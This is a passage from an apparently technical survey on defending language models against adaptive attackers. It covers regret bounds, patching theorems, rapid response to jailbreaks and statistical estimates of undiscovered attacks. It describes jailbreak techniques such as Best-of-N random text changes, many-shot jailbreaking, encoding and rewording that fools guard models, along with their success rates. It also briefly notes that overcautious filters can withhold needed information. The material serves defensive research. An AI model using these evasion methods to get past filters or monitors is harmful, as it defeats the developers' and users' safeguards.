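A defender who knows the rewards can still be wrong about what the attacker is trying to maximise. In another of their examples, the defender has a budget of 9 and two targets worth 1 and 10 to the attacker. Against an attacker who wants profit, the best defence spends all 9 on the larger target, which leaves a profit of 1 on each. But an attacker who wants the highest return per unit of cost will then take the smaller target, where the return is infinite because the cost is zero. The defender can use the same reactive rule against both attackers.

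The guarantee covers the attacker's profit, which may be only weakly related to the defender's loss. For example, an attacker who deletes a user's files for fun earns almost nothing but still harms the user. If the defender scales each increase in weight by the damage the attack did, the regret bound applies to the defender's own losses.

The defender must also be able to move its budget without penalty, which is a harder condition to meet. A developer can move reviewers' hours from one attack family to another within a day, but it cannot recover the months it spent retraining a model. The assumption that each unit of spending adds a little to the attacker's cost also does not account for half-finished patches. Barth and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fits a manager's view of security better than an engineer's.

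### When attackers respond to the defence

A defender with low regret can still suffer a large avoidable loss. In the earlier example, the spammer values spam at 3 and deletion at 1, while the defender loses 1 from spam and 4 from deletion. Suppose the defender raises c, the probability of checking for spam, by a small step after each spam attack and lowers it by four times as much after each deletion. The spammer sends spam while c is below 3/4 and deletes files once c passes 3/4. Play therefore settles near c = 3/4, with four spam attacks for every deletion. This is the same mixture as in the simultaneous game, and the average loss is again 0.8.

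The defender's regret is close to zero because every fixed c would lose 0.8 against that mixture of attacks. But by reacting, the defender gave up the advantage of moving first. If the defender had held c at 0.74 from the start, the spammer would have sent only spam and the loss would have been 0.26.

Still, this defender's average loss in the long run is at most 0.8, plus its small regret. For any mixture of spam and deletion, always checking for one of the two would lose at most 0.8 on average. The maximin strategy gives the same guarantee, but this defender does better if attackers don't adapt. If they always sent spam, c would approach 1 and the loss would approach 0.

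Balcan and colleagues use a stricter benchmark, the best fixed commitment against the same sequence of attackers, with each attacker responding to that commitment. If all the attackers are spammers, the benchmark is a loss of 0.25. But the defender has to know every attacker type that might appear and its payoffs. Only the order in which the types appear can be unknown.

The algorithm first reduces the possible commitments to a short list. With a spammer who switches at c = 3/4 and a vandal who switches at c = 1/4, the defender need only consider values of c at or next to 0, 1/4, 3/4 and 1. If the defender can identify each attacker's type after the attack, it can calculate what that attacker would have done at all four values and update four weights. If it sees only which target was attacked, it uses some randomly chosen rounds to estimate how common each type is.

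For n targets and k attacker types, the defender's total regret over T rounds grows at most in proportion to √(T n²k ln(nk)) when the defender sees each attacker's type, and to T^(2/3) nk ln^(1/3)(nk) when it sees only which target is attacked. Playing a thousand times as many rounds therefore cuts the bound on average regret per round by a factor of about 32 in the first case and 10 in the second.

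Without a known list of types, no algorithm can guarantee low regret against this benchmark. In the proof by Balcan and colleagues, the defender loses 1 per attack unless its coverage lies in a particular interval, and each new attacker's interval is a randomly chosen half of the previous one. The defender can only guess which half comes next, so it loses about T/2 over T attacks. Yet a fixed coverage in the last interval would have lost nothing, because that interval lies inside all the earlier ones. After 20 attackers, the interval is about a millionth of the original range. Real attackers are unlikely to follow such a sequence, but a guarantee for all sequences has to cover it.

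Attackers also remember past defences, and someone who met strong checks last month may have moved to another company's product. A comparison that treats the list of attackers as fixed ignores the attacks that a stricter defence would have prevented. To account for this, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed policy regret, which compares the defender's loss with what it would have lost if it had used another strategy throughout and the attacker had reacted to that strategy. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) agrees, arguing that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation against an adaptive opponent.

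Arora and colleagues proved that no algorithm given only its own losses can guarantee that average policy regret falls to zero against an attacker with unlimited memory. For example, an attacker might decide whether to stay permanently based on the first week's defence, which the defender cannot go back and change. If the attacker remembers only a limited number of rounds, the defender can keep each strategy for more rounds than that and judge it by its average loss. Balcan and colleagues mention a variant of their method that holds each commitment for roughly √T rounds, which also gives attackers time to observe it.

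### Waiting for the weakest link

Reacting to attacks can make sense even when the defender could have fixed every flaw in advance. In the iterated weakest link model, the defender chooses in each round which threats to protect against, if any. The attacker then exploits the remaining flaw that is cheapest to attack. Only the attacker knows these costs.

Suppose a system has ten flaws, each of which costs 1 to fix, and only two are cheap enough to be worth attacking. A defender who knew which two would fix them for 2. One who doesn't know can fix all ten for 10, or wait for each of the two attacks and fix the flaw it reveals. If each attack costs the defender 2, waiting is better, at a total cost of 2 × (2 + 1) = 6. Fixing a few flaws at random first doesn't help, because each fix costs 1 and saves only 0.6 on average. Fixing all ten becomes better than waiting once each attack costs the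 defender more than 4.

British banks faced this kind of uncertainty when chip-based checks stopped card fraud in shops and at domestic cash machines. Fraud moved to foreign cash machines that lacked the same protection and to purchases made without the card, where losses rose well above forecasts. Many banks then began issuing card readers for online payments.

The calculation assumes that the same party bears the harm from an attack and the cost of a repair. But when an AI agent leaks a user's mailbox, the user suffers much of the harm, while the developer saves the cost of the repair. A developer that counts only its own losses will too often wait until someone has been harmed before repairing a flaw.

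### Losses that end the game

Barth and colleagues limit their result to attacks that the defender can survive, since a catastrophe leaves no later round in which to use what the defender learned. Average regret can be small even when a catastrophe is likely. With three families, the bound allows about 23 extra unblocked attacks in 1,000 and 234 in 100,000, so the rate falls tenfold. But if each extra attack had a 1% chance of ruining the company, the chance of ruin from those attacks alone would be about 21% over the shorter period and 90% over the longer one.

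In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out that most algorithms with regret guarantees essentially try every behaviour, which is safe only if all mistakes are recoverable. In their model, each round's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the objective is to maximise the product of these chances. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) explains that total regret must then shrink towards zero as the number of rounds grows. It is not enough for total regret to grow more slowly than the number of rounds.

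The learner can ask a mentor what to do. Plaut and colleagues prove that in general it must either ask constantly or face near-certain catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn by standard methods, both the regret and the rate of questions can fall to zero. For an AI agent, the mentor might be a person who approves deletions and payments. This would limit the damage while the defender learns, but an attacker could try to deceive that person.

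### Rapid response to jailbreaks

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested whether a developer can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing one example. They attacked three language models with six jailbreak strategies, including one that escalates gradually over a conversation and one that encodes the request. Each model had a separate filter that screened what users wrote.

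For each strategy, the defender saw as few as one successful attack. Another language model then wrote 1,000 imitations of it aimed at different harmful requests, a step that Peng and colleagues call proliferation. They used these imitations to build five defences, including automatically written search patterns, a retrained filter and extra text added to each user's message. They tested the defences on new attacks from the same six strategies and on altered versions of those strategies, such as one that used a different code.

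The retrained filter did best. After one example per strategy, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on the same strategies and by 93.6% on the altered versions. Search patterns cut the rate more than 15-fold on the same strategies but lost much more of their effect on the altered ones. The imitations helped the retrained filter a great deal. Across both tests, attacks succeeded 12% of the time when it learned from the observed examples alone and about 1.3% when it also had all the imitations.

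Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. Peng and colleagues suspect this is partly because they trained the filter on harmless requests from the same collection they used to measure refusals.

These reductions are impressive for so little data. Multiplicative weights needs someone to define the attack families first, whereas proliferation builds an approximate family from one attack. But the researchers chose the altered versions in advance, so no attacker saw the new filter and looked for a way round it. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know the method may design attacks against it. They also assume that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, and they recommend rapid response mainly where a single failure does little harm.

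Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) later tested how defences of this kind hold up over time in *JailbreaksOverTime*, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. When they retrained it weekly on its own classifications, with no new human labels, the miss rate fell from 4% to 0.3% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

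This works because most jailbreaks in the collection changed slowly. Many came from a public website, and Piet and colleagues sampled them according to users' votes, so the changes partly reflect what was popular there. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it. Retraining also fails against a completely new kind of attack, since a detector that misses the attack labels it harmless and then learns from that label. As a second defence, they extract the suspected jailbreak from a message, combine it with known harmful requests, and see whether the model complies. This test missed more jailbreaks overall than the retrained detector, but it caught some new kinds that the detector had missed.

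*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) offers another way to notice new attacks, by flagging inputs that look unlike its training data. *AdaptiveGuard* reports that existing filters blocked as few as 12% of attacks from jailbreak methods they had not trained on, while its own filter blocked all of them after a median of two updates. The updated filter did less well on the kind of data it had originally trained on, scoring 85% on F1, a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms. A standard filter scored 80% after the same updates.

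The most direct evidence from live use comes from the security company Sangfor. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has updated the company's filter since April 2026. The system takes 16 to 24 hours to cover a new threat, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. In two months it handled 14 of 15 new threats without a person taking over. Some of the researchers work for Sangfor, and although the results show that the filter learned each threat, they don't show what attackers tried next.

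The system also requires staff to confirm each threat and supply at least 30 examples, compared with the single example in *Rapid Response*. Sangfor gathers new jailbreak techniques partly from its own red team and from published research, so it doesn't always have to wait for 30 attacks. It learned of new categories of harm, such as requests for help with illegal gambling, mainly from customers who reported that the filter had let such requests through.

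*GuardrailAgent* (2026) periodically runs an automated search for new jailbreak datasets and research papers and adds them to the collections that its filter consults. It uses a dataset's popularity as a rough sign of quality. This can prepare a defender for published attacks that nobody has yet tried on its system, but not for techniques that their inventors keep secret.

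## Attack surfaces too large to list

A security game starts from a list of targets, and multiplicative weights needs someone to sort attacks into families first. But a language model accepts any text, so nobody can write down every attack on it. People often call such an attack surface unbounded, which can mean finite but too large to list, infinite, or still growing. These cause different problems.

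### Three meanings of "unbounded"

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000^1,000 possible prompts of exactly 1,000 tokens, a number with 4,699 digits. Only some of these prompts are attacks, and the defender doesn't know which.

The security game is still well defined with this many targets, but it can't be solved target by target, because the defender would have to compute a coverage probability and solve a linear program for every prompt. If the defender could check for a million specific prompts at once and spread those checks evenly over all possible prompts, each prompt's coverage probability would be about 10^−4,693. Learning the attacker's payoffs is also infeasible, since even Clinch needs roughly one query per target.

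The regret bound for multiplicative weights guarantees nothing useful over 1,000 rounds, even though it depends on ln N, which is only about 10,820 here. The bound is about 2,326, while the defender cannot lose more than 1,000 in that time. It falls below the largest possible loss only after about 5,410 rounds, and the defender would still have to store a weight for every prompt.

If prompts can have any length, the attack surface may be countably infinite, so the attacks could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. With m checks, at most 100m attacks can have coverage of 1% or more, and infinitely many have less. The game may also have no equilibrium. Suppose the defender covers attack 1 with probability 1/2, attack 2 with probability 1/4, attack 3 with probability 1/8 and so on, and every unblocked attack is worth 1 to the attacker. The attacker's expected payoffs are then 1/2, 3/4,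 7/8 and so on. The attacker can always do better by choosing a later attack, so it has no best response. An algorithm that solves one optimization problem per target would never finish, and a query bound that grows with the number of targets would be infinite.

An attack surface can also be finite at any moment but keep growing as developers add tools and lengthen the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Majumdar and Chavan give the example of many-shot jailbreaking, which steers the model towards forbidden behaviour with more demonstrations than a short context window can hold. The defender may be able to solve this month's game, but each new target competes for the same checks and adds a constraint to every program. Old query responses also lose their value, because an attacker who preferred spam to deletion last month may prefer something that became possible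 this month.

### Vassilev's incompleteness argument

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) argues that no fixed set of guardrails can stop every attack. Guardrails here are all the rules, filters and monitors that enforce a policy about what the system may do. The argument has five steps and adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved.

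1. Prompts can have any length. Adding harmless text to a forbidden prompt makes a longer forbidden prompt, so there are infinitely many of them.
2. The guardrails act as a checker, which accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify.
3. Only finitely many programs are at most n bits long, and each outputs at most one prompt. For infinitely many forbidden prompts x, it is therefore true that every program that outputs x is longer than n bits.
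4. Suppose the checker could verify this statement for some forbidden prompt. A program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all proofs, and output the first prompt for which it found a valid proof. Writing down n takes only about log₂ n bits and the rest of the program has a fixed length, so for large n the whole program is shorter than n bits. It would output a prompt that no program so short can output, which is a contradiction.
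5. The checker therefore cannot verify some true statements about forbidden prompts. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy.

The last conclusion does not follow. The checker can't verify a statement about the length of the shortest program that produces the prompt, but a filter can block the prompt without knowing that length. Suppose the policy forbids every prompt that contains the word "bomb". Infinitely many prompts contain it, and the checker cannot prove how long the shortest program is for most of them, yet a very simple filter blocks them all. A filter that blocks every prompt also stops every attack. The search in step 4, as Vassilev writes it, goes through the forbidden prompts in order of length, and a program that could pick out every forbidden prompt of a given length would already be a perfect filter.

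Vassilev's version for finite context windows has another gap. If programs of at most n bits can output every forbidden prompt, the statement in step 3 is false for all of those prompts. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker never accepts the statement, but the theorem requires a true statement that the checker cannot verify.

The journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the article in May 2026. *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems*, from NIST, the US standards institute where Vassilev works, then presented the article as proof that some prompt will always get past the guardrails. Vassilev's advice is sensible whether or not the proof works. He recommends constant red teaming, continual updates and quick recovery from successful attacks, so that new attacks cost more than attackers can afford.

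### Policies that no filter can enforce exactly

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, give a better argument for a narrower claim. They consider a filter on the outputs of a model that could produce any finite text. Such a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some program can determine in finite time whether any given output is forbidden.

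A filter can always detect phrases on a banned list, but no filter can block exactly those programs that would ever delete a file. Suppose someone takes any program, removes its ability to delete files, and adds an instruction to delete one when it finishes. A perfect filter would block the new program if and only if the original finishes, and Turing proved that no program can predict in every case whether another will finish.

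If the policy is undecidable, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes. If a filter made only finitely many, the developer could list them as exceptions, and the corrected filter would decide the policy, which is impossible. So a finite number of patches cannot make the filter perfect if each patch fixes only one output. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) similarly proves that no finite blacklist can block every member of a broad class of dangerous programs.

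Filters can still make few mistakes on average. Amer and colleagues show that, for any fixed distribution of outputs, some filter blocks everything forbidden and hardly ever blocks anything permitted. It passes a finite list of common permitted outputs and blocks the rest. They also warn that an average error rate is a poor guide to performance against an adversary, who chooses inputs to find the filter's mistakes.

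### Patching a finite attack surface

In October 2026 Majumdar and Chavan replied to Vassilev. They accept his claim about fixed defences but let the defender keep patching. Suppose the attacks are x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and the defender patches xₙ in round n. The defence is incomplete in every round, but each attack is eventually patched and stays blocked.

Their main theorem covers a finite attack surface with N attacks and has three conditions:

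- Persistent discovery: in every round, the defender finds each open attack with probability at least ε, whatever happened in earlier rounds.
- Effective repair: the defender closes every attack it finds before the next round.
- Retention: a closed attack stays closed.

Under these conditions, an open attack survives a round with probability at most 1 − ε, and t rounds with probability at most (1 − ε)^t. The probability that at least one attack is still open is no larger than the sum of the N separate probabilities. If T is the number of rounds needed to close them all, then

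P(T > t) ≤ N(1 − ε)^t.

The right-hand side shrinks to zero, so the defender eventually closes every attack with probability 1. Since (1 − ε)^t is at most e^(−εt), the defender has at least a 1 − δ chance of finishing within ln(N/δ)/ε rounds, rounded up. With 10,000 attacks and ε = 0.001, for example, 13,816 rounds give at least a 99% chance.

A large N delays the defender by more than the logarithm alone would, because it also forces ε down. If the defender finds at most k attacks in a round, the discovery probabilities of N open attacks add up to at most k, so the smallest is at most k/N. Suppose one in a billion of the 1,000-token prompts is an attack and the defender finds a million attacks per round. Then ε is at most about 10^−4,684, and the defender would never finish in practice.

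### Every attack closed, but never all at once

When the attack surface grows, Majumdar and Chavan require persistent discovery for each attack only after that attack first becomes possible. There may be infinitely many attacks, and their discovery probabilities can differ. Majumdar and Chavan prove that, with probability 1, the defender eventually closes every attack for good. For any fixed context length, there is also a time by which the defender has closed every attack that fits in that length.

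A defender may eventually patch every attack without ever having all of them patched at once. Suppose new features add 100 attacks a month and the defender patches 80 a month, oldest first. By month 50, the defender will have patched every attack from the first 40 months, and it will eventually patch each later attack too. But the backlog grows by 20 attacks a month, so 800 are open at the end of month 40, and an attacker needs only one of them.

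Majumdar and Chavan also allow discovery to become harder over time, as long as each round's probabilities of finding and fixing an attack sum to infinity. If the defender finds and fixes an attack with probability 1/t in round t, starting with round 2, the chance that it is still open after round n is 1/n, which falls to zero. If the probability is 1/t², the attack has a 50% chance of staying open forever. A red team that reduces its testing of an area too quickly may therefore never find an attack there, even if it never stops testing.

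Discovery in these theorems includes learning about an attack from an incident, after it has already harmed someone.

### Patching whole families

A patch that closes a whole family of attacks can save an enormous amount of work. Majumdar and Chavan consider a defender who draws one of N attacks uniformly at random in each round and patches only that attack. When k attacks are still open, the chance of drawing one of them is k/N, so the average wait is N/k draws. Adding the waits for every k from N down to 1 gives N·H_N draws, where

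H_N = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/N.

Patching all 10,000 attacks takes about 97,900 draws. The defender patches the first 9,900 in about 46,000 draws but needs about 51,900 more for the last 100, because it keeps drawing attacks it has already patched.

If the attacks fall into 100 families of equal size and each patch closes a family, the same argument gives 100·H_100, or about 519 draws, regardless of how many attacks each family contains.

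The relative sizes of the families matter, though. If one family contains a single attack and the other 99 share the remaining 9,999 equally, the defender needs 10,000 draws on average to find the single attack, about 19 times as many as it needed to close all 100 families when they were equal in size. Random testing is weakest against rare families, which a determined attacker has good reason to look for.

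Patches can also be unreliable. If each patch has a 50% chance of closing its whole family, and failed patches do not reopen anything, the average for equal families doubles to about 1,037 draws. This estimate does not apply if patches always leave part of a family open. For example, the filter that Peng and colleagues retrained for rapid response stopped most but not all altered jailbreaks.

### How well real patches meet the conditions

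Fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, can undo earlier patches. Majumdar and Chavan cite Qi and colleagues (2025), who found that later fine-tuning can disrupt a model's safety training when that training is shallow. A developer who fine-tunes a model to write better code could therefore make it vulnerable again to attacks unrelated to code.

Even a small rate of patch loss prevents the defender from ever finishing. Suppose each round closes an open attack with probability 1% and reopens a closed one with probability 0.1%. The share of open attacks then settles at about 9%, or about 909 out of 10,000. More rounds do not reduce this number, but finding attacks faster or losing fewer patches would.

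Updated filters have done better in tests, but these tests do not establish retention in the sense the theorem requires. *AdaptiveGuard* reports little forgetting after updates, but it measures this on the kind of prompts the filter was originally trained on, which does not show whether each new update preserved the patches for earlier jailbreaks. Ming and colleagues report that their filter kept its general screening ability over six rounds of updates and did better than static filters on the six threats it had learned. A filter can do both and still let through some individual attacks it used to block.

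Majumdar and Chavan propose regression tests that cover every stored attack and a set of harmless prompts, so a filter cannot pass by blocking everything. They built a prototype in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, using attacks from garak, an automated scanner.

If a system's answers vary from run to run, one retest in which an attack fails is not enough to show that it has been fixed. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing in all of 299 tries, so a developer who wants to be 95% confident that an attack's success rate is below 1% needs 299 retests in which it always fails. With 10,000 stored attacks, that is almost 3 million runs for each release.

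Rewording challenges the assumption that a patch closes a whole family of attacks. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested six guard models, which screen another model's answers. A small language model reworded each answer, and they kept the rewordings it judged to have the same meaning. At least one rewording changed the verdict to safe for 36% to 75% of the answers that a guard model had confidently rated unsafe, depending on the guard model. For answers confidently rated safe, the verdict changed less than 1% of the time.

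These were rewordings of a model's answers, not of attacks, and some may have changed the meaning without the small model detecting it. But nobody chose them to fool the guard model, and an attacker who searched for rewordings that did would probably succeed more often. Pinneri and Louizos then trained each guard model to score all rewordings of an answer similarly. This cut the average rate of changed verdicts by 45% to 81%, but none of the six models became fully consistent.

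The training also affected styles the models had not trained on, such as legal language and pirate talk. After training, the larger Llama Guard model rated some rewording unsafe for 10% of the answers it had confidently rated safe, up from 6%. For the larger Granite Guardian model, the share rose from 19% to 27%. A patch that makes a filter more consistent on familiar wording can therefore cause more false alarms in other styles.

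Persistent discovery is the hardest condition to verify. A defender could meet it on a finite surface by testing one random prompt per round, but ε would be far too small to help. A red team that concentrates on promising attacks finds far more, but it has no chance of finding a class of attacks it never considers. Majumdar and Chavan point out that finding a greater variety of attacks does not prove that every open attack has a chance of discovery. The defender cannot check this from its own records either, because they contain only the attacks it found.

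### Guarantees for a restricted set of inputs

A defender can also guarantee protection against a limited class of attacks without patching them one by one. Majumdar and Chavan cite erase-and-check, a method by Kumar and colleagues (2024) that protects against attackers who disguise a harmful request by adding a limited number of tokens. The defender erases tokens in every way the limit allows and runs a safety filter on each result. One of the results is the original request, so the disguise fails if the filter recognises that request as harmful.

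The number of checks the defender needs depends on where the attacker can add tokens. If the attacker can add up to 20 tokens at the end of a prompt, the defender needs 21 checks. If the attacker can add up to three tokens anywhere in a prompt that ends up 100 tokens long, the defender needs 166,751. More checks also give the filter more chances to raise a false alarm. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who rewords the request or spreads it over several messages.

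Limiting the length of inputs or outputs helps less than one might expect. Amer and colleagues note that a perfect filter always exists for outputs of limited length, because a finite list could record the correct verdict on each. But if the policy is undecidable, no general method can construct such a filter for every length limit. Someone would still have to work out the verdicts, and the list would be far too long to store.

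Restricting actions is more practical. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on named actions if it sees every action and can stop each one beforehand. A developer could, for example, make an agent ask the user before it deletes any file. The monitor does not need to predict what the agent's code will do or recognise an email that misled the agent. OpenAI's check of web addresses against an index works in a similar way, because it can always determine whether an address is in the index.

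A ban has to name actions a program can recognise, and these may not match the harm the developer wants to prevent. A ban on deletion without approval does not stop an agent from overwriting a file with nonsense, and it interrupts a user who wants to delete 500 files. Blocking information can also do harm. Amer and colleagues argue that an overcautious filter may withhold a warning or remedy that somebody needs.

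*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) examines whether to monitor programs or approve them in advance. In one example, a program searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem, is true. A monitor could catch the forbidden action if it happened, but nobody can currently certify that it never will.

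A time limit makes every program checkable, but Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must take nearly the whole limit on some programs. In simulations on 2.2 million random programs, these hard cases were atypical and came from programs built to be hard. A developer can avoid many of them by approving only programs that come with a proof of safety it can check, but this also rejects safe programs that nobody has proved safe.

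Developers also have to update any such guarantee as the product changes. If a developer gives an agent a new tool that can empty a folder, a monitor that blocks only the old delete command will not block the new tool.

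## Jailbreak discovery as search and sampling

A defender can use its records of the attacks it has found to estimate how many it has missed. If nearly every success in a month of testing repeats a recorded attack, the testers have probably seen most of what their methods can find, whereas if half the successes are new, many attacks probably remain. Sampling models quantify this intuition by treating the search for attacks as a series of random draws, each with some chance of exposing a flaw. They leave out the attacker's payoffs.

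### Flaws that turn up only once

Ecologists face the same problem when they trap insects in a rainforest and want to know how many species they have missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their methods to fuzzing, with each test input as an insect and each kind of program behaviour, such as a crash at a particular place in the code, as a species. For a red team, an attempt corresponds to an insect and an attack family to a species.

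The main tool is the Good-Turing estimate:

chance that the next attempt exposes a new family ≈ f₁/n,

where n is the number of attempts so far and f₁ is the number of families that have turned up exactly once. If 5,000 attempts expose 120 attack families, 40 of them once, the chance is 40/5,000, or 0.8%. To see why this works, pick one of the 5,000 attempts at random and pretend that it came last. It would have exposed a new family only if no other attempt hit the same family, and that is true of 40 attempts.

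The 0.8% is the combined chance of all the unseen families, however many there are. To estimate their number, ecologists also count the species that turned up exactly twice, f₂, and calculate f₁²/(2f₂). If 20 of the 120 families turned up twice, the estimate is 1,600/40 = 40 unseen families, each of which would appear about once in 5,000 attempts. The true number may be much higher, because thousands of extremely rare families could share a tiny part of the 0.8%.

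Böhme cites an argument by Hamlet and Taylor that a campaign that finds no flaws, however long, gives no confidence that the program is free of them. *STADS* offers a statistical answer, which *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) also describes. The tester counts every kind of behaviour, harmful or not. The first flaw would be a new kind, so the chance that the next test shows any new kind is an upper limit on the chance that it exposes a flaw. A fuzzer can automatically record which path an input takes through a program, but a red team would have to decide what counts as a new kind of answer from a language model. A grader who files a partial leak under "refusal" would make the limit too low.

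Böhme tested the estimates on six programs, with a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing. The fuzzer built new inputs from earlier ones that had reached new code, so its inputs were not independent. This biases the estimates, but the bias shrank as the tests accumulated. Böhme calls the study preliminary, but the result is encouraging for automated red teaming, which also builds on its successes.

### The rising cost of the next flaw

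Let pᵢ be the chance that one attempt hits family i. After n attempts, the tester has missed that family with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the expected number of families found is

S(n) = Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ].

Suppose the families have chances of 1/10, 1/100, 1/1,000 and so on. The tester expects to find about 2.7 of them in 1,000 attempts and 3.7 in 10,000. Each additional family takes ten times as many attempts as the last.

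Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, tested almost 300 open-source programs using more than four years of computing time. They found that a tester had to keep multiplying the number of machines to find a steady number of additional flaws in the same time. They simulated the extra machines by speeding up recorded runs and assumed that machines can share their discoveries without overhead, so real testing would need more computing.

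Adding machines shortens the time needed to find known flaws again. In one set of programs, 512 machines would expose in under a minute the same flaws that one machine exposed in 5 hours and 40 minutes. An attacker with a large budget will therefore quickly find any flaw that the defender knows about but has not fixed.

The same attacker gains much less if the defender has patched every flaw it found. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google runs its fuzzers on 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five critical flaws and fixes them. By their estimate, an attacker with twice as many machines would have at most about a 15% chance of finding another critical flaw in a month. This estimate assumes that the attacker uses the same fuzzer in the same way as Google.

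Extrapolation can also fail for a single tool. In a three-month run on the program libxml2, the fuzzer's code coverage grew in two separate phases. A forecast based on the first phase would have missed the second. Something similar could happen when a red team discovers a new technique that makes many other attacks possible.

### What two teams' overlap reveals

A defender can also estimate how many jailbreak families remain undiscovered by having two teams search independently. Suppose one team finds 60 families, the other finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's families. If it also found half of all families, there are 100, and since the teams have found 80 different ones between them, 20 remain.

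The estimate is much too low when some families of flaws are easy for every team to find and others are hard for every team. Suppose there are 100 easy families, which each team finds with probability 0.9, and 100 hard ones, which each team finds with probability 0.1. On average, each team finds 100 families, and 82 of these are found by both. The estimated total is then 100 × 100/82, or about 122. The teams have found 118 families between them, so the estimate implies that about four remain, when 82 actually do.

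The error goes the other way if the teams divide the work, because their lists then overlap less than independent lists would. A developer should therefore let both teams search everywhere but choose teams with different backgrounds and tools. Even then, the overlap gives no evidence of families that neither team could find.

### Trying the same request many times

An attacker can also send many versions of one harmful request. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At least one succeeds with probability

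1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 1%, this is 63% after 100 attempts and over 99% after 500.

The formula assumes that the attempts differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that either the attack or its target must involve some randomness. Sending the same message 1,000 times to a model that always gives it the same answer amounts to one attempt.

Requests also differ in difficulty, which changes the shape of the curve. The table compares requests that all have p = 5% with requests whose p is spread evenly between 0 and 10%, so the average p is the same in both sets.

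| Attempts per request | Requests still blocked, p = 5% for all | Requests still blocked, p from 0 to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 62% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 9.9% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 1.0% |

In the second set, the easy requests soon succeed and the hard ones remain. From 100 attempts on, each tenfold increase in attempts cuts the blocked share by a factor of about ten. The blocked share follows a power law, falling in proportion to n^(−b), here with b = 1. If more of the requests have a p close to zero, b is smaller. With b = 0.3, a tenfold increase in attempts only halves the blocked share.

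*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under mild conditions, the curve follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1). This explained why the blocked share for Llama 3 8B, a small open model, had fallen faster than any power law. Every request in the test succeeded within the allowed number of attempts, so the set had no near-impossible requests to slow the decline.

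### Best-of-N jailbreaking and its forecasts

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that made random changes to the text of 159 harmful requests, such as scrambled letters and odd capitals, and sent up to 10,000 versions of each. At least one version worked for 89% of the requests on GPT-4o and for 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where a single unaltered request worked 0.6% of the time. With only 100 versions of each request, the attack worked for 50% of requests on GPT-4o, at a total cost of $9, and for 41% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

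With 500 attempts per request, changing the text between attempts succeeded on at least 3.5 times as many requests as repeating it unchanged, on all three models compared. Better techniques also reduce the number of attempts needed. Adding many-shot jailbreaking cut the number needed for 74% success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6,000 to 274.

Hughes and colleagues found that a successful jailbreak prompt worked only about 20% of the time when they sent it again, so a few failed replays after a patch are weak evidence that the patch worked.

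They also fitted a power law to the success rate over the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the rate after 10,000. For text, the predictions were off by 4.4 percentage points on average. The predictions were consistently too low for the models on which the attack eventually succeeded most often.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, needed only 100 attempts per request. They fitted a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to the values of p. One of its parameters, α, gives the exponent of the power law, so that

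blocked share after N attempts ≈ blocked share after n attempts × (n/N)^α.

If 40% of requests are still blocked after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 20% will be blocked after 1,000. The paper's predictions for 1,000 attempts were off by an average of 1.66 points according to its abstract and 1.25 according to its introduction. A simple baseline was off by an average of 12.04 points.

Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can reverse with more attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text did worse than a specialised attacking model on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. A developer that tests each attack once may therefore defend against the wrong one first.

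*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes the power law. In Biroli's model, p varies across requests, but near-impossible requests are rarer than a power law requires, so the exponent slowly increases with the number of attempts. If this is right, forecasts from small tests will underestimate a persistent attacker, as Hughes and colleagues' forecasts did for the weakest models.

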